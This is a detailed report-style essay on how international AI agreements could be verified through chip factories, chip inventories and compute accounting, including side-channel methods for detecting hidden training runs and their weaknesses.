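Baker organises inspections around the ways a state might cheat. A state could declare a factory's machines but understate their output, so inspectors would put instruments on the machines or their power supply, check purchases of materials and watch the gates. It could also hide extra machines in a declared building. To find those, inspectors would search the site, compare the building with its plans, and look for machine parts coming in as well as chips going out. If a state built a whole factory in secret, the verifier would rely on satellites, suppliers' sales records and inspections of suspicious sites.

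Baker offers this plan to show that inspectors could adapt nuclear methods to chips, not as a policy recommendation. The number of sites should be manageable. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of factories making the leading AI chips at fewer than 20. Baker's cost estimate assumes that inspectors can measure output without interrupting production. Baker warns that the cost could be much higher if they cannot.

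Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms*, would add a register of production sites and a record of every transfer of components between firms. Inspectors would audit stocks, interview employees and check that a factory had the capacity it claimed. Scher and Thiergart also consider tracking the hundreds or thousands of people with the skills to design or make frontier chips, since a secret factory would be very difficult to build without them. That might work well, but many states would object to having people's careers monitored.

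Inspectors need different evidence for different rules. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists three possible rules for a factory: shut down, make no more than a set number of chips, or make only approved designs. A shutdown is probably the easiest to verify, because satellite images and electricity use can show that a factory is idle. To enforce a limit on the number of chips, inspectors have to count the chips leaving the factory. To enforce approved designs, someone has to check that the circuits on the wafer match the approved ones, and those circuits are among the chip designer's most valuable secrets.

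### Phone chips, old stock and other gaps

The same factories also make phone processors. SMIC's advanced lines, for example, produce both Huawei's phone chips and its AI chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell the two apart, partly because AI chips carry so much high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's chips do, but not all Chinese AI chips do. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's AI chips in 2026, about 750,000 units, probably use a slower kind of memory because HBM is scarce. Counting HBM stacks would miss these chips, so inspectors would have to examine the logic dies or count every large processor, whatever its purpose.

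Factory monitoring also misses whatever a party made or bought before the monitoring began. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million AI dies made by TSMC. At two dies per chip, that is enough for about 1.45 million 910C chips, a model Huawei sold in 2025. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a production target of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, but that figure includes dies already in inventory. A monitor at a wafer factory would miss the stockpiled dies, but one at a packaging plant would count them as they were made into chips, which is a good reason to put the main count there. Only an inventory can find finished chips already in data centres.

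Monitoring also has to account for unfinished chips. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Huawei AI chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. If SMIC started 20,000 wafers a month, it would have about 160,000 in progress on the day monitoring began. Inspectors would have to record those wafers or wait about eight months before they could match inputs to outputs.

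A factory's boundaries aren't always clear. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings that worked as a single factory, connected by an automated track that carries wafers between them. The United States had sanctioned only one of them. Inspectors who watched the gate of only one building would likewise miss what entered or left through the other.

The largest gap is a supply chain outside the monitored one. SMIC already makes AI chips without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, although Scher and Thiergart think that tracking components such as these would probably make it feasible to prevent secret chip production for years. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and produces more defects. TrendForce, a market research firm, puts the yield of SMIC's newest processes at around 20 per cent.

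A secret factory could be dangerous even with a low yield. Huawei's latest chip has about half the performance of an H100, so 50,000 H100-equivalents would take about 100,000 chips, or 200,000 working dies. The formula above gives 143 dies of 400 mm² per wafer, of which about 29 would work at a 20 per cent yield. The factory would therefore need about 7,000 wafers, which would take seven months on a line that processed 1,000 a month, plus the time to complete the last wafers. It would also need memory and packaging, which would give the verifier other chances to detect it.

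Chinese suppliers are trying to replace more foreign equipment. Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026) reports a claim by MetaX, a Chinese chip designer, that it has been mass-producing an AI chip with an entirely domestic process since May. The newspaper is state-owned and MetaX has a product to sell, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Epoch AI expects China to lack its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If a domestic supply chain matures, the verifier will learn less about Chinese production from the records of ASML and the Korean memory makers, and will depend more on access that China grants.

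### Supply-chain pacts against rivals

Governments already monitor parts of this supply chain, mainly to keep technology from their rivals. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories call protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour and plan working groups on supply chains and security. They also want to keep these technologies from "hostile actors", according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* notes that Pax Silica, the wider coalition behind the San Francisco Declaration, rests on a non-binding political declaration.

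South Korea and the United States, home to the three leading HBM makers, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, were not among the first ten signatories, although Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* reports that American officials expected the Dutch to sign the following week. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA.

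The declaration's members cooperate to keep technology from states such as China. An arms control agreement would require them to give China evidence about their own factories, and the declaration does not provide for verification between rivals.

Export controls could still make later verification easier. Scher and Thiergart support shared controls on chipmaking equipment because such controls limit the number of countries that inspectors would have to cover. Licences also create records that would help a verifier work out which machines went where. For example, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that the US Commerce Department would require Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel to obtain licences before installing American equipment in factories in China.

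But controls also give China reasons to build factories that foreign suppliers know little about. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026) argues that the controls have sped up China's efforts to do without American technology. Chinese state media have an interest in portraying the controls as a failure, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that they still severely limit Huawei's output. The controls can reduce China's chip output now and also make its supply chain less visible later. They also encourage smuggling. Epoch AI includes smuggled memory in its estimate of Huawei's production, and China would be reluctant to declare chips that exposed the smugglers.

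Inspections could also help the United States tighten its export controls. TrendForce says that restrictions on equipment and spare parts leave SMIC little room to expand. An inspector inside SMIC might see which machines were idle and which parts were missing, and American officials could then restrict those parts. As long as the controls remain, Chinese officials have a good reason to keep inspectors out, even if they intend to comply with the agreement.

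The United States could offer to license some equipment or memory for Chinese factories that accept monitoring, much as the MIRI draft offers chips to states that join. China would gain supplies, and the verifier would gain access and records. Washington would have to give up part of its lead in computing, which it is unlikely to do while it believes the export controls are working.

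## The inventory stage: counting and locating chips and data centres

Factory records can show how many AI chips a party should have, but not where those chips are now. They also leave out chips the party bought before anyone monitored the factories. An inventory has to fill both gaps with a chip registry, which lists chips with their owners and locations. Inspectors keep checking the registry against what they find in the buildings.

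### Keeping the accounts

Baker's plan for adapting nuclear inspection methods to chips covers data centres as well as factories. Each chip would carry a unique identifier. The state would report the identifier, type and location of every chip to an international organisation and update the list as chips moved. Data-centre chips would be allowed in only five kinds of place: a production site, a data centre, a storage site, a site that destroys old chips, or a vehicle travelling between them. Keeping them anywhere else would break the rules, whatever they were for.

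The accounts for a country or a single site follow one equation:

expected stock = opening stock + chips received − chips shipped out − chips destroyed

A country that starts the year with 400,000 chips, receives 120,000, exports 30,000 and destroys 50,000 should end it with 440,000. If inspectors count 432,000, then 8,000 are missing. A clerical error, a theft or a secret project could explain the gap. At the speeds assumed earlier, 8,000 chips would need about a year to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the verifier has less than that to find the cause.

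The figures for chips received come from factory, customs and sales records, preferably the seller's as well as the buyer's. To test the figures for chips in stock, inspectors choose identifiers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. A printed serial number is easy to copy, so a better tag is a secret key inside the chip. The inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the signature identifies the chip. Inspectors can also seal servers or cabinets. If a seal is intact at the next visit, they do not have to recount what is behind it. The IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year.

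Chips are easiest to lose track of when they move or wear out. Baker suggests cameras and satellite positioning for the vehicles that carry them. Inspectors would watch old chips being destroyed, or the owner would have to store them until they were obsolete. A country with a million chips that each last five years retires 200,000 a year, and diverting 5 per cent of those would supply 10,000 chips for a hidden site.

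When the numbers do not match, the verifier needs options short of accusing the state of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of escalating responses. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, then demand more intrusive checks there. After that, it could ask for a temporary shutdown of the cluster or impose a partial penalty.

### How many chips inspectors have to check

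Inspectors do not need to look at every chip. If a share f of the chips on the list is missing, a chip drawn at random is present with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all find a chip with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing, 299 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. So after about 300 checks that find no missing chips, inspectors can say with 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent are missing. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the inventory, so sampling seems to take little work even when the inventory is large.

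The verifier cares about how many chips are missing, and 1 per cent of a 100,000-chip inventory is 1,000 chips. When the missing share f is small, ruling it out takes roughly 3/f checks. In an inventory of a million chips, 1,000 missing chips are only 0.1 per cent, so ruling out a gap of that size takes about 3,000 checks.

| Chips on the list | Missing chips | Share missing | Clean checks needed for 95% confidence |
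|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Inspectors can spread these checks over time, as long as they finish before the missing chips could complete a forbidden run. A smaller diversion takes more checks to detect, but the missing chips also need longer to complete the run, so the number of checks needed per year stays the same. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 380 random checks a year for every million listed chips give a 95 per cent chance of discovering that chips are missing before the run ends, whether 1,000 are missing and need eight years or 10,000 are missing and need 290 days. If the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would need a hundred times as many checks a year.

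The formula assumes that each check works. If inspectors recognised a missing or substituted chip only half the time, they would need about twice as many checks. It also assumes that the host cannot influence the draw or prepare for it, so Baker recommends short notice and random timing.

More seriously, the draw can only test chips that are on the list, so even ten thousand clean checks would provide no evidence about chips the state never declared. Baker therefore has inspectors look for extra chips as well as missing ones. They would search the building as they would a factory, count everything in the server rooms, and watch the exits while they worked. But they can't search a building they don't know about. As Baker and colleagues point out, a state that wants to cheat will choose the route on which the verifier is least likely to catch it. If random checks have a 95 per cent chance of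 exposing a diversion and the verifier has a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret site, the system has only about a 30 per cent chance of catching a state that cheats.

### Locating a chip from a distance

A verifier can also establish roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and replies, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

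greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, even if the signals travelled at the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the real distance is probably under 400 kilometres. This rules out Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and conclude that the chip lies where the circles overlap.

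The delay gives only a maximum distance. A busy network can make a nearby chip look far away, so a slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved. A fast reply is stronger evidence, but only that the secret key is nearby. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting this key as the main security problem. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading companies. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

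Physical inspection needs none of this technology. According to *Mechanisms*, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but they would need access to the data centres. Remote checks would require new chips or an additional processor beside each existing one. Their advantages are that the verifier could repeat them every hour and that they might reveal no more than a chip's general location. The two methods work best together, with remote checks covering the weeks between visits and inspectors confirming that the keys are still inside the right chips. Neither method locates an unlisted chip that does not respond to signals.

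### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States is preparing to require a version of these checks for the chips it exports. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the bill needed for inclusion in the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package before the bill could become law, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

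The Act may not lead to remote tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Audits at the customer's site would count as one. ZDNet Korea also reports that the committee's version did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, and Eastland describes the December version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. The objection is sound, because the sampling formula fails if the owner knows when the inspectors are coming. The Commerce Department could still fix this when it writes the rules.

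In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its staff privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this from MIT Technology Review and adds that the staff put nothing in writing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is better evidence that tracking is feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use the software to supply location data for American government audits. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export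 control compliance* says the software covers over 100,000 chips.

Fleet Intelligence is an open-source program that customers install on their servers, and it sends data to a service Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it works on Nvidia's last three generations of chips, and that the two newest can also prove their identity cryptographically. An early version estimated location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia plans to inspect equipment after delivery as well. It has not announced a deadline for the neoclouds, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties.

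So far this is a small part of an inventory, since the 100,000 chips are less than 2 per cent of the number that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. When the software was still voluntary, Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline to use it. The new rule narrows that gap for neoclouds. For other operators, a missing report from a chip means little unless somebody knows that the chip should be reporting.

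A treaty between the United States and China could not simply adopt Nvidia's system, because it would need timing servers that neither side could control alone. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors into Chinese systems. Nvidia denies this, and Jacobs reports that the software cannot disable a chip. Even so, China would be very unlikely to accept an inventory that depended on an American company's servers, and the United States would want equivalent checks on Huawei's chips.

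### Chips that have already gone missing

Smuggling cases offer some evidence that chips are hard to follow after a sale. American prosecutors have charged smuggling rings with trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China, TRT World reports. In March 2026 they charged three more people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each.

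At the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips. A billion dollars would buy about 32,000, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in three months. The actual chip counts would be lower because the sums often include servers and other equipment, but losses on this scale would matter to an agreement on large training runs.

Confirmed flows of restricted chips are much smaller than suspected ones. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips moving along regional routes. It also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and that Nvidia's chief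 executive says his company has counted all its chips there. The purchases don't prove smuggling, but the dispute shows why a registry that outsiders can check would be useful, because the public now has only Nvidia's word for the count.

These cases involve traders hiding from governments, but if a treaty were violated, the government itself might be hiding the violation, and it would control customs records and the police. However, a treaty would give inspectors rights at both ends of a shipment, which American export officials do not have in China.

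### Breakout time and the limit of 16 chips

An inventory will always miss some chips. How many it can afford to miss depends on breakout time, and the formula from the beginning gives:

breakout time = threshold in FLOP ÷ (number of hidden chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that rate achieved)

The table again uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip and a utilisation of 40 per cent.

| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
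|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 5 years | about 500 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Article V would require owners to place every linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. The commentary by If Anyone Builds It estimates that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which makes an H100 about twice as fast. With more precise arithmetic and lower utilisation, the run would take about five years. In either case, a single cluster just below the 16-chip limit would be a poor way to break the ban.

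A hundred such clusters, however, would have 1,600 chips between them, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they could work on one run without losing efficiency. They would lose some efficiency, but developers are getting better at spreading training over many sites, and *Mechanisms* warns that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres for this reason. The draft's protection therefore depends on how many small clusters exist as well as on how big each one is. The draft only requires parties to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales and notice new clusters, and *If Anyone Builds It* says many loose chips are unlikely to remain once the clusters are on record.

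Under consolidation, large data centres would stay where they are, in private hands, and accept monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this is necessary because today's chips are not secure enough for remote supervision. It estimates that developing suitable security features would take two to five years, and fitting them to existing chips another one or two if those chips were already being tracked.

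Parties could also consolidate chips in steps, declaring data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would match the work to the number of inspectors, but it would give owners of smaller sites warning and time to hide their chips. It would be safer for every owner to declare at once and for chips to then be moved from the largest sites first, since declaring chips takes much less time than moving them.

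The limit of 16 chips suits a treaty that bans runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. An agreement that only required states to declare runs above 10²⁶ FLOP could probably tolerate a much higher limit, because even 1,000 hidden chips would need eight years to complete a run of that size. A higher limit would spare most universities and small companies. It would still have to fall as better algorithms achieved more with the same computation, and Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computing could hold indefinitely.

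### Finding sites that nobody declared

*If Anyone Builds It* says that hidden data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. It expresses uncertainty about sites with 1,000 chips and says those with fewer than 100 would be really difficult to find. These estimates are the judgements of people who want a halt, and don't come from a trial in which one team hid data centres and another looked for them. Electricity use makes it plausible that larger sites are easier to find. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts and 10,000 use 14 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes. Sixteen chips use 22 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office block.

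Together with the breakout times, these judgements favour the more modest agreement. A site with 10,000 chips takes 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give intelligence agencies some time to find it. A site with 1,000 chips reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and nobody is confident of finding it. Enforcing MIRI's limit would therefore depend mainly on domestic police powers, sales records and informants, which is a weakness if the government itself is cheating.

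Satellites can show construction, power lines and, in infrared, waste heat, though Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement because a state with enough effort could hide a site from them or spread its chips over many small sites. But concealment usually requires unusual construction and specialised contractors, so more people know about the site.

Spending and equipment orders also leave records. The chips for a site of 10,000 H100s would cost over $300 million at the mid-2025 price, and the owner would also need transformers, cooling plant and network equipment. Auditors can check whether a company's spending matches the computing it declares, and suppliers can say where they sent large orders. Landlords and power companies also know a lot about the sites they serve. When the landlord of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia ended its contract in April, 68.4 megawatts of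 capacity became available, enough for nearly 50,000 H100s on the assumption above. But documents can be forged, and a state project can pay from a secret budget.

Baker and colleagues give more weight to evidence from staff. Published papers list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, without counting everyone who built or maintained the data centres. Under a formal programme, staff could see some of what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to isolate them. Inspectors could also interview employees separately and compare their answers. A violator would respond by using a small, loyal and closely watched team. This becomes more practical as AI systems take over engineering work, so evidence from staff may become less useful.

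The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants for tips about chip smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that informants could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, that employers could not retaliate against them, and that officials would have to start investigating credible reports within 60 days. The House had not yet voted on the bill. The scheme suits traders and company staff, who can go to the authorities, but a domestic law is unlikely to protect someone working on a secret government project from those same authorities.

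Tips from intelligence agencies have mattered most in finding undeclared nuclear facilities. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of the sites mainly or entirely from national intelligence services. In Iraq, it was using exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Its routine inspections did not lead it to the sites in any of the four states. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on intelligence in the same way, and would contribute the right to inspect suspected sites. The intelligence agencies best placed to help it would be American and Chinese, and each would have reasons to exaggerate or to protect its sources.

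Several weak methods of finding hidden sites can be fairly effective together. If satellites had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a site, and financial records and informants each had a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 71 per cent. This assumes that the three are independent, which is optimistic, since a state that hides a site well from one is probably also trying to hide it from the others.

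### What inspections would cost

Baker compared the burden of inspecting chips with that of the IAEA inspections states already accept. Chip inspections compare favourably by number of visits. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, while estimates of the number of large data centres worldwide ranged from 100 to 1,000 when Baker wrote in 2023, and only some of those held advanced AI chips.

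Baker deliberately assumed a very large stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. A 90 per cent chance of detection would then take between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year. The upper figure is about three and a half times the roughly 165,000 items that the IAEA examines, a count that includes seals and an estimate for its physical inventories. With a more realistic stock of 10 million chips and a violation that needed 10,000, the same formula requires only about 2,300 checks.

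Lost working time is harder to estimate. If each nuclear plant loses two days of production a year to inspections, the loss is about 0.002 per cent of world output. For chips, Baker estimated a loss of 0.006 per cent, assuming that examining one chip would put 100 out of use for a day and that AI chips produced all of the world's output. The second assumption is extreme and raises the estimate.

Baker calls these figures extremely rough, but they suggest that money would not be the main obstacle. The estimate for lost time could still be too low for a particular company. The chips in a large training run work in sync, so removing 100 could hold up thousands unless the operator had spares ready. Inspectors could avoid most of this delay by checking chips during planned maintenance, though this would make inspections more predictable. The calculation also leaves out consumer graphics cards,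 and an agreement that covered them would require inspections at far more places.

### What an inventory reveals

An inventory tells the verifier where a country's data centres are and how much computing power the country has in total. If the registry covers government clusters, it also shows which sites do military work and how large they are. This information could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues consider it less sensitive than information about what the chips are doing, because the address of a data centre does not help a competitor build a better model.

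Baker replies that states have accepted comparable disclosures before. Nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspectors also worked close to secret centrifuges and missiles, under precautions that would suit a data centre. Hosts escorted the inspectors throughout and examined their equipment on arrival, and surveillance cameras did not transmit live pictures.

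The reply is convincing for large commercial data centres, whose locations are mostly public already, but less so for military ones. Satellites had photographed many American and Soviet bases for years before the two countries exchanged lists of them, so the lists revealed less than they seemed to. Satellite images cannot show which floor of a commercial data centre is used by an intelligence agency. The two superpowers also had many missiles, some in hardened silos or at sea, whereas a country's computing may sit in a few dozen ordinary buildings. Baker and colleagues suggest that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the danger of attack, but shielding a data centre that covers several hectares would be expensive.

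The national chip total can be sensitive even if every address is public. A government with fewer working chips than its rival believes may want to keep that secret, as the British Admiralty did with its stocks between the wars. Sealed declarations could delay the disclosure of individual sites, but the verifier needs the total from the start to calculate how many chips are missing.

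## The use stage: measuring computation without seeing the work

An inventory can confirm that a party has 200,000 chips in a data centre, but not whether the chips were used during the year to answer customers' questions or to train an undeclared model. The use stage addresses that question without inspecting the code, the data or the model.

### Balancing the accounts

The usual method is compute accounting. The operator declares its jobs, and the verifier compares their total with the work the chips could have done:

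number of chips × rated FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds = sum of declared jobs + unexplained remainder

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve, which was 40 per cent in the earlier examples. If the remainder is below the compute threshold, the chips cannot have completed an undeclared run above it.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 200,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second do about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If the declared jobs come to 5 per cent less, the gap is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a whole training run at a threshold of 10²⁶. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since it would disappear if the chips had achieved 38 per cent of their rated speed instead of 40. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier would have to know the average utilisation to within about 1.6 percentage points.

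Closing the accounts every month would not solve this, because an operator could save a hidden run at the end of one month and continue it in the next. Each month's gap might be only about 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5 per cent of the month's work, so the verifier has to add up the gaps over time and across data centres. The problem also grows with the stock of chips. In a country with ten million chips of this speed, a 5 per cent gap would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about every six days.

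*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes measuring computation in chip-hours. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the entries. The operator must then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at the assumed speed, out of the 1.75 billion that 200,000 chips provide in a year. Chip-hours are easier to count than FLOP, but a chip can do two things in the same hour. If answering questions leaves part of a chip's capacity free, the operator can use that part for training.

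A verifier could in principle track electricity or algorithms instead of computation. Baker and colleagues prefer computation because electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up almost no physical space, so tracking either would be more intrusive.

### The four subgoals

Compute accounting achieves one of the four subgoals into which Baker and colleagues divide verification. Their subgoals correspond roughly to the stages used here.

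| Subgoal | Example of a check | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate | A developer reports a model, and the verifier checks the data, code and computation that produced it | Content |
| Declared uses have the required properties | The verifier confirms the model's results on a test of whether it helps people build weapons | Content |
| Declarations account for all large uses of known sites | A data centre lists its large users and their computing, and the verifier checks that the list is complete | Use |
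| No large sites are hidden | A state lists its large clusters, and the verifier looks for others | Inventory |

If all four claims are true, every large use of computing complies with the rules. But a party could still combine smaller violations. It might do 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a run in the unexplained remainder of a known data centre's computing and another 5 × 10²⁵ at a hidden site. The total would exceed the 10²⁶ limit, though neither part would. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as checking each subgoal against half the overall limit.

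A verifier can pursue the subgoals in parallel, and an agreement with a narrow aim can skip some. An agreement to declare every large run requires a full account of the computation used, so the verifier needs some way to tell whether any unexplained computation was training.

### Operator logs and chip counters

Operators already log which customer or team used which chips and for how long, and these logs supply the list of declared jobs. The logs can distinguish any kinds of work the operator labels, but they reveal customers and projects, and they are only as reliable as the operator. A cloud company has little reason to falsify them for a customer, but it might do so if its government ordered it to.

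Nvidia chips also have built-in counters that measure power, temperature, memory use and the traffic in and out of the chip, among other things. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, then trained a classifier to tell training from other work. The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of other work, so a verifier that checked 10,000 jobs that weren't training would have about 300 false alarms to sort out.

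Rahman and Tajdari then tried to fool their own classifier. Over five rounds they developed 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. Its accuracy fell below 90 per cent on five families, and in the hardest cases it was between 43 and 87 per cent. A classifier trained on one model of data-centre chip was usually more than 90 per cent accurate on another, but much less accurate when moved between consumer and data-centre chips.

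The counters disclose no weights, training data or code, but a year of readings would show when a laboratory trained its models and for how long. Reading the counters does not slow the chip. Rahman and Tajdari contrast this with a more detailed profiling tool, which adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time.

The results apply best to a cloud company monitoring its customers, who cannot alter the counters. An operator that controls the whole machine could report invented readings or replay old ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that the chip sign its measurements with a secret key, as it would in a location check. That doesn't help if the operator can extract the key or feed false values to the component that signs them. Monitoring a rival state this way would require hardware protection against both.

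### Measuring the current to a single chip

A verifier can avoid this problem by using its own outside sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy.

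The method works because training includes steps that inference lacks. In both, the chip runs data forward through the model, but in training it then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and an optimiser updates the weights. Memory speed limits this last step more than arithmetic speed does, so the chip briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip was the most useful signal for identifying training.

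They also tested four disguises. A classifier trained on three of them caught the fourth at least 99 per cent of the time, with one exception. The exception was a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The operator spaced these small updates between stretches of inference, which cut detection to between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a rule for detecting the dip raised it to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with training the whole model. An operator that loses 69 per cent of its speed needs more than three times as many chip-hours, which makes the run harder to fit into the unexplained remainder.

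These classifiers need examples of training, and an operator may invent a disguise that resembles none of them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that looked different. The system flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. When training alternated with inference, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

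An alarm from this system means the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless scientific computing. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation. The operator has to declare every kind of work in advance, because the system flags permitted work that is missing from the reference recordings.

The worse danger is that an operator corrupts the recording of permitted work, about 28 minutes long, that the system uses to set its alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to that recording, the system completely missed the hidden run that was hardest to detect, and it raised no extra false alarms that would have revealed the fault. It still recognised undisguised training, so a test using only undisguised training would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to watch the recording being made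 and then test the system with examples similar to the disguised training they are worried about.

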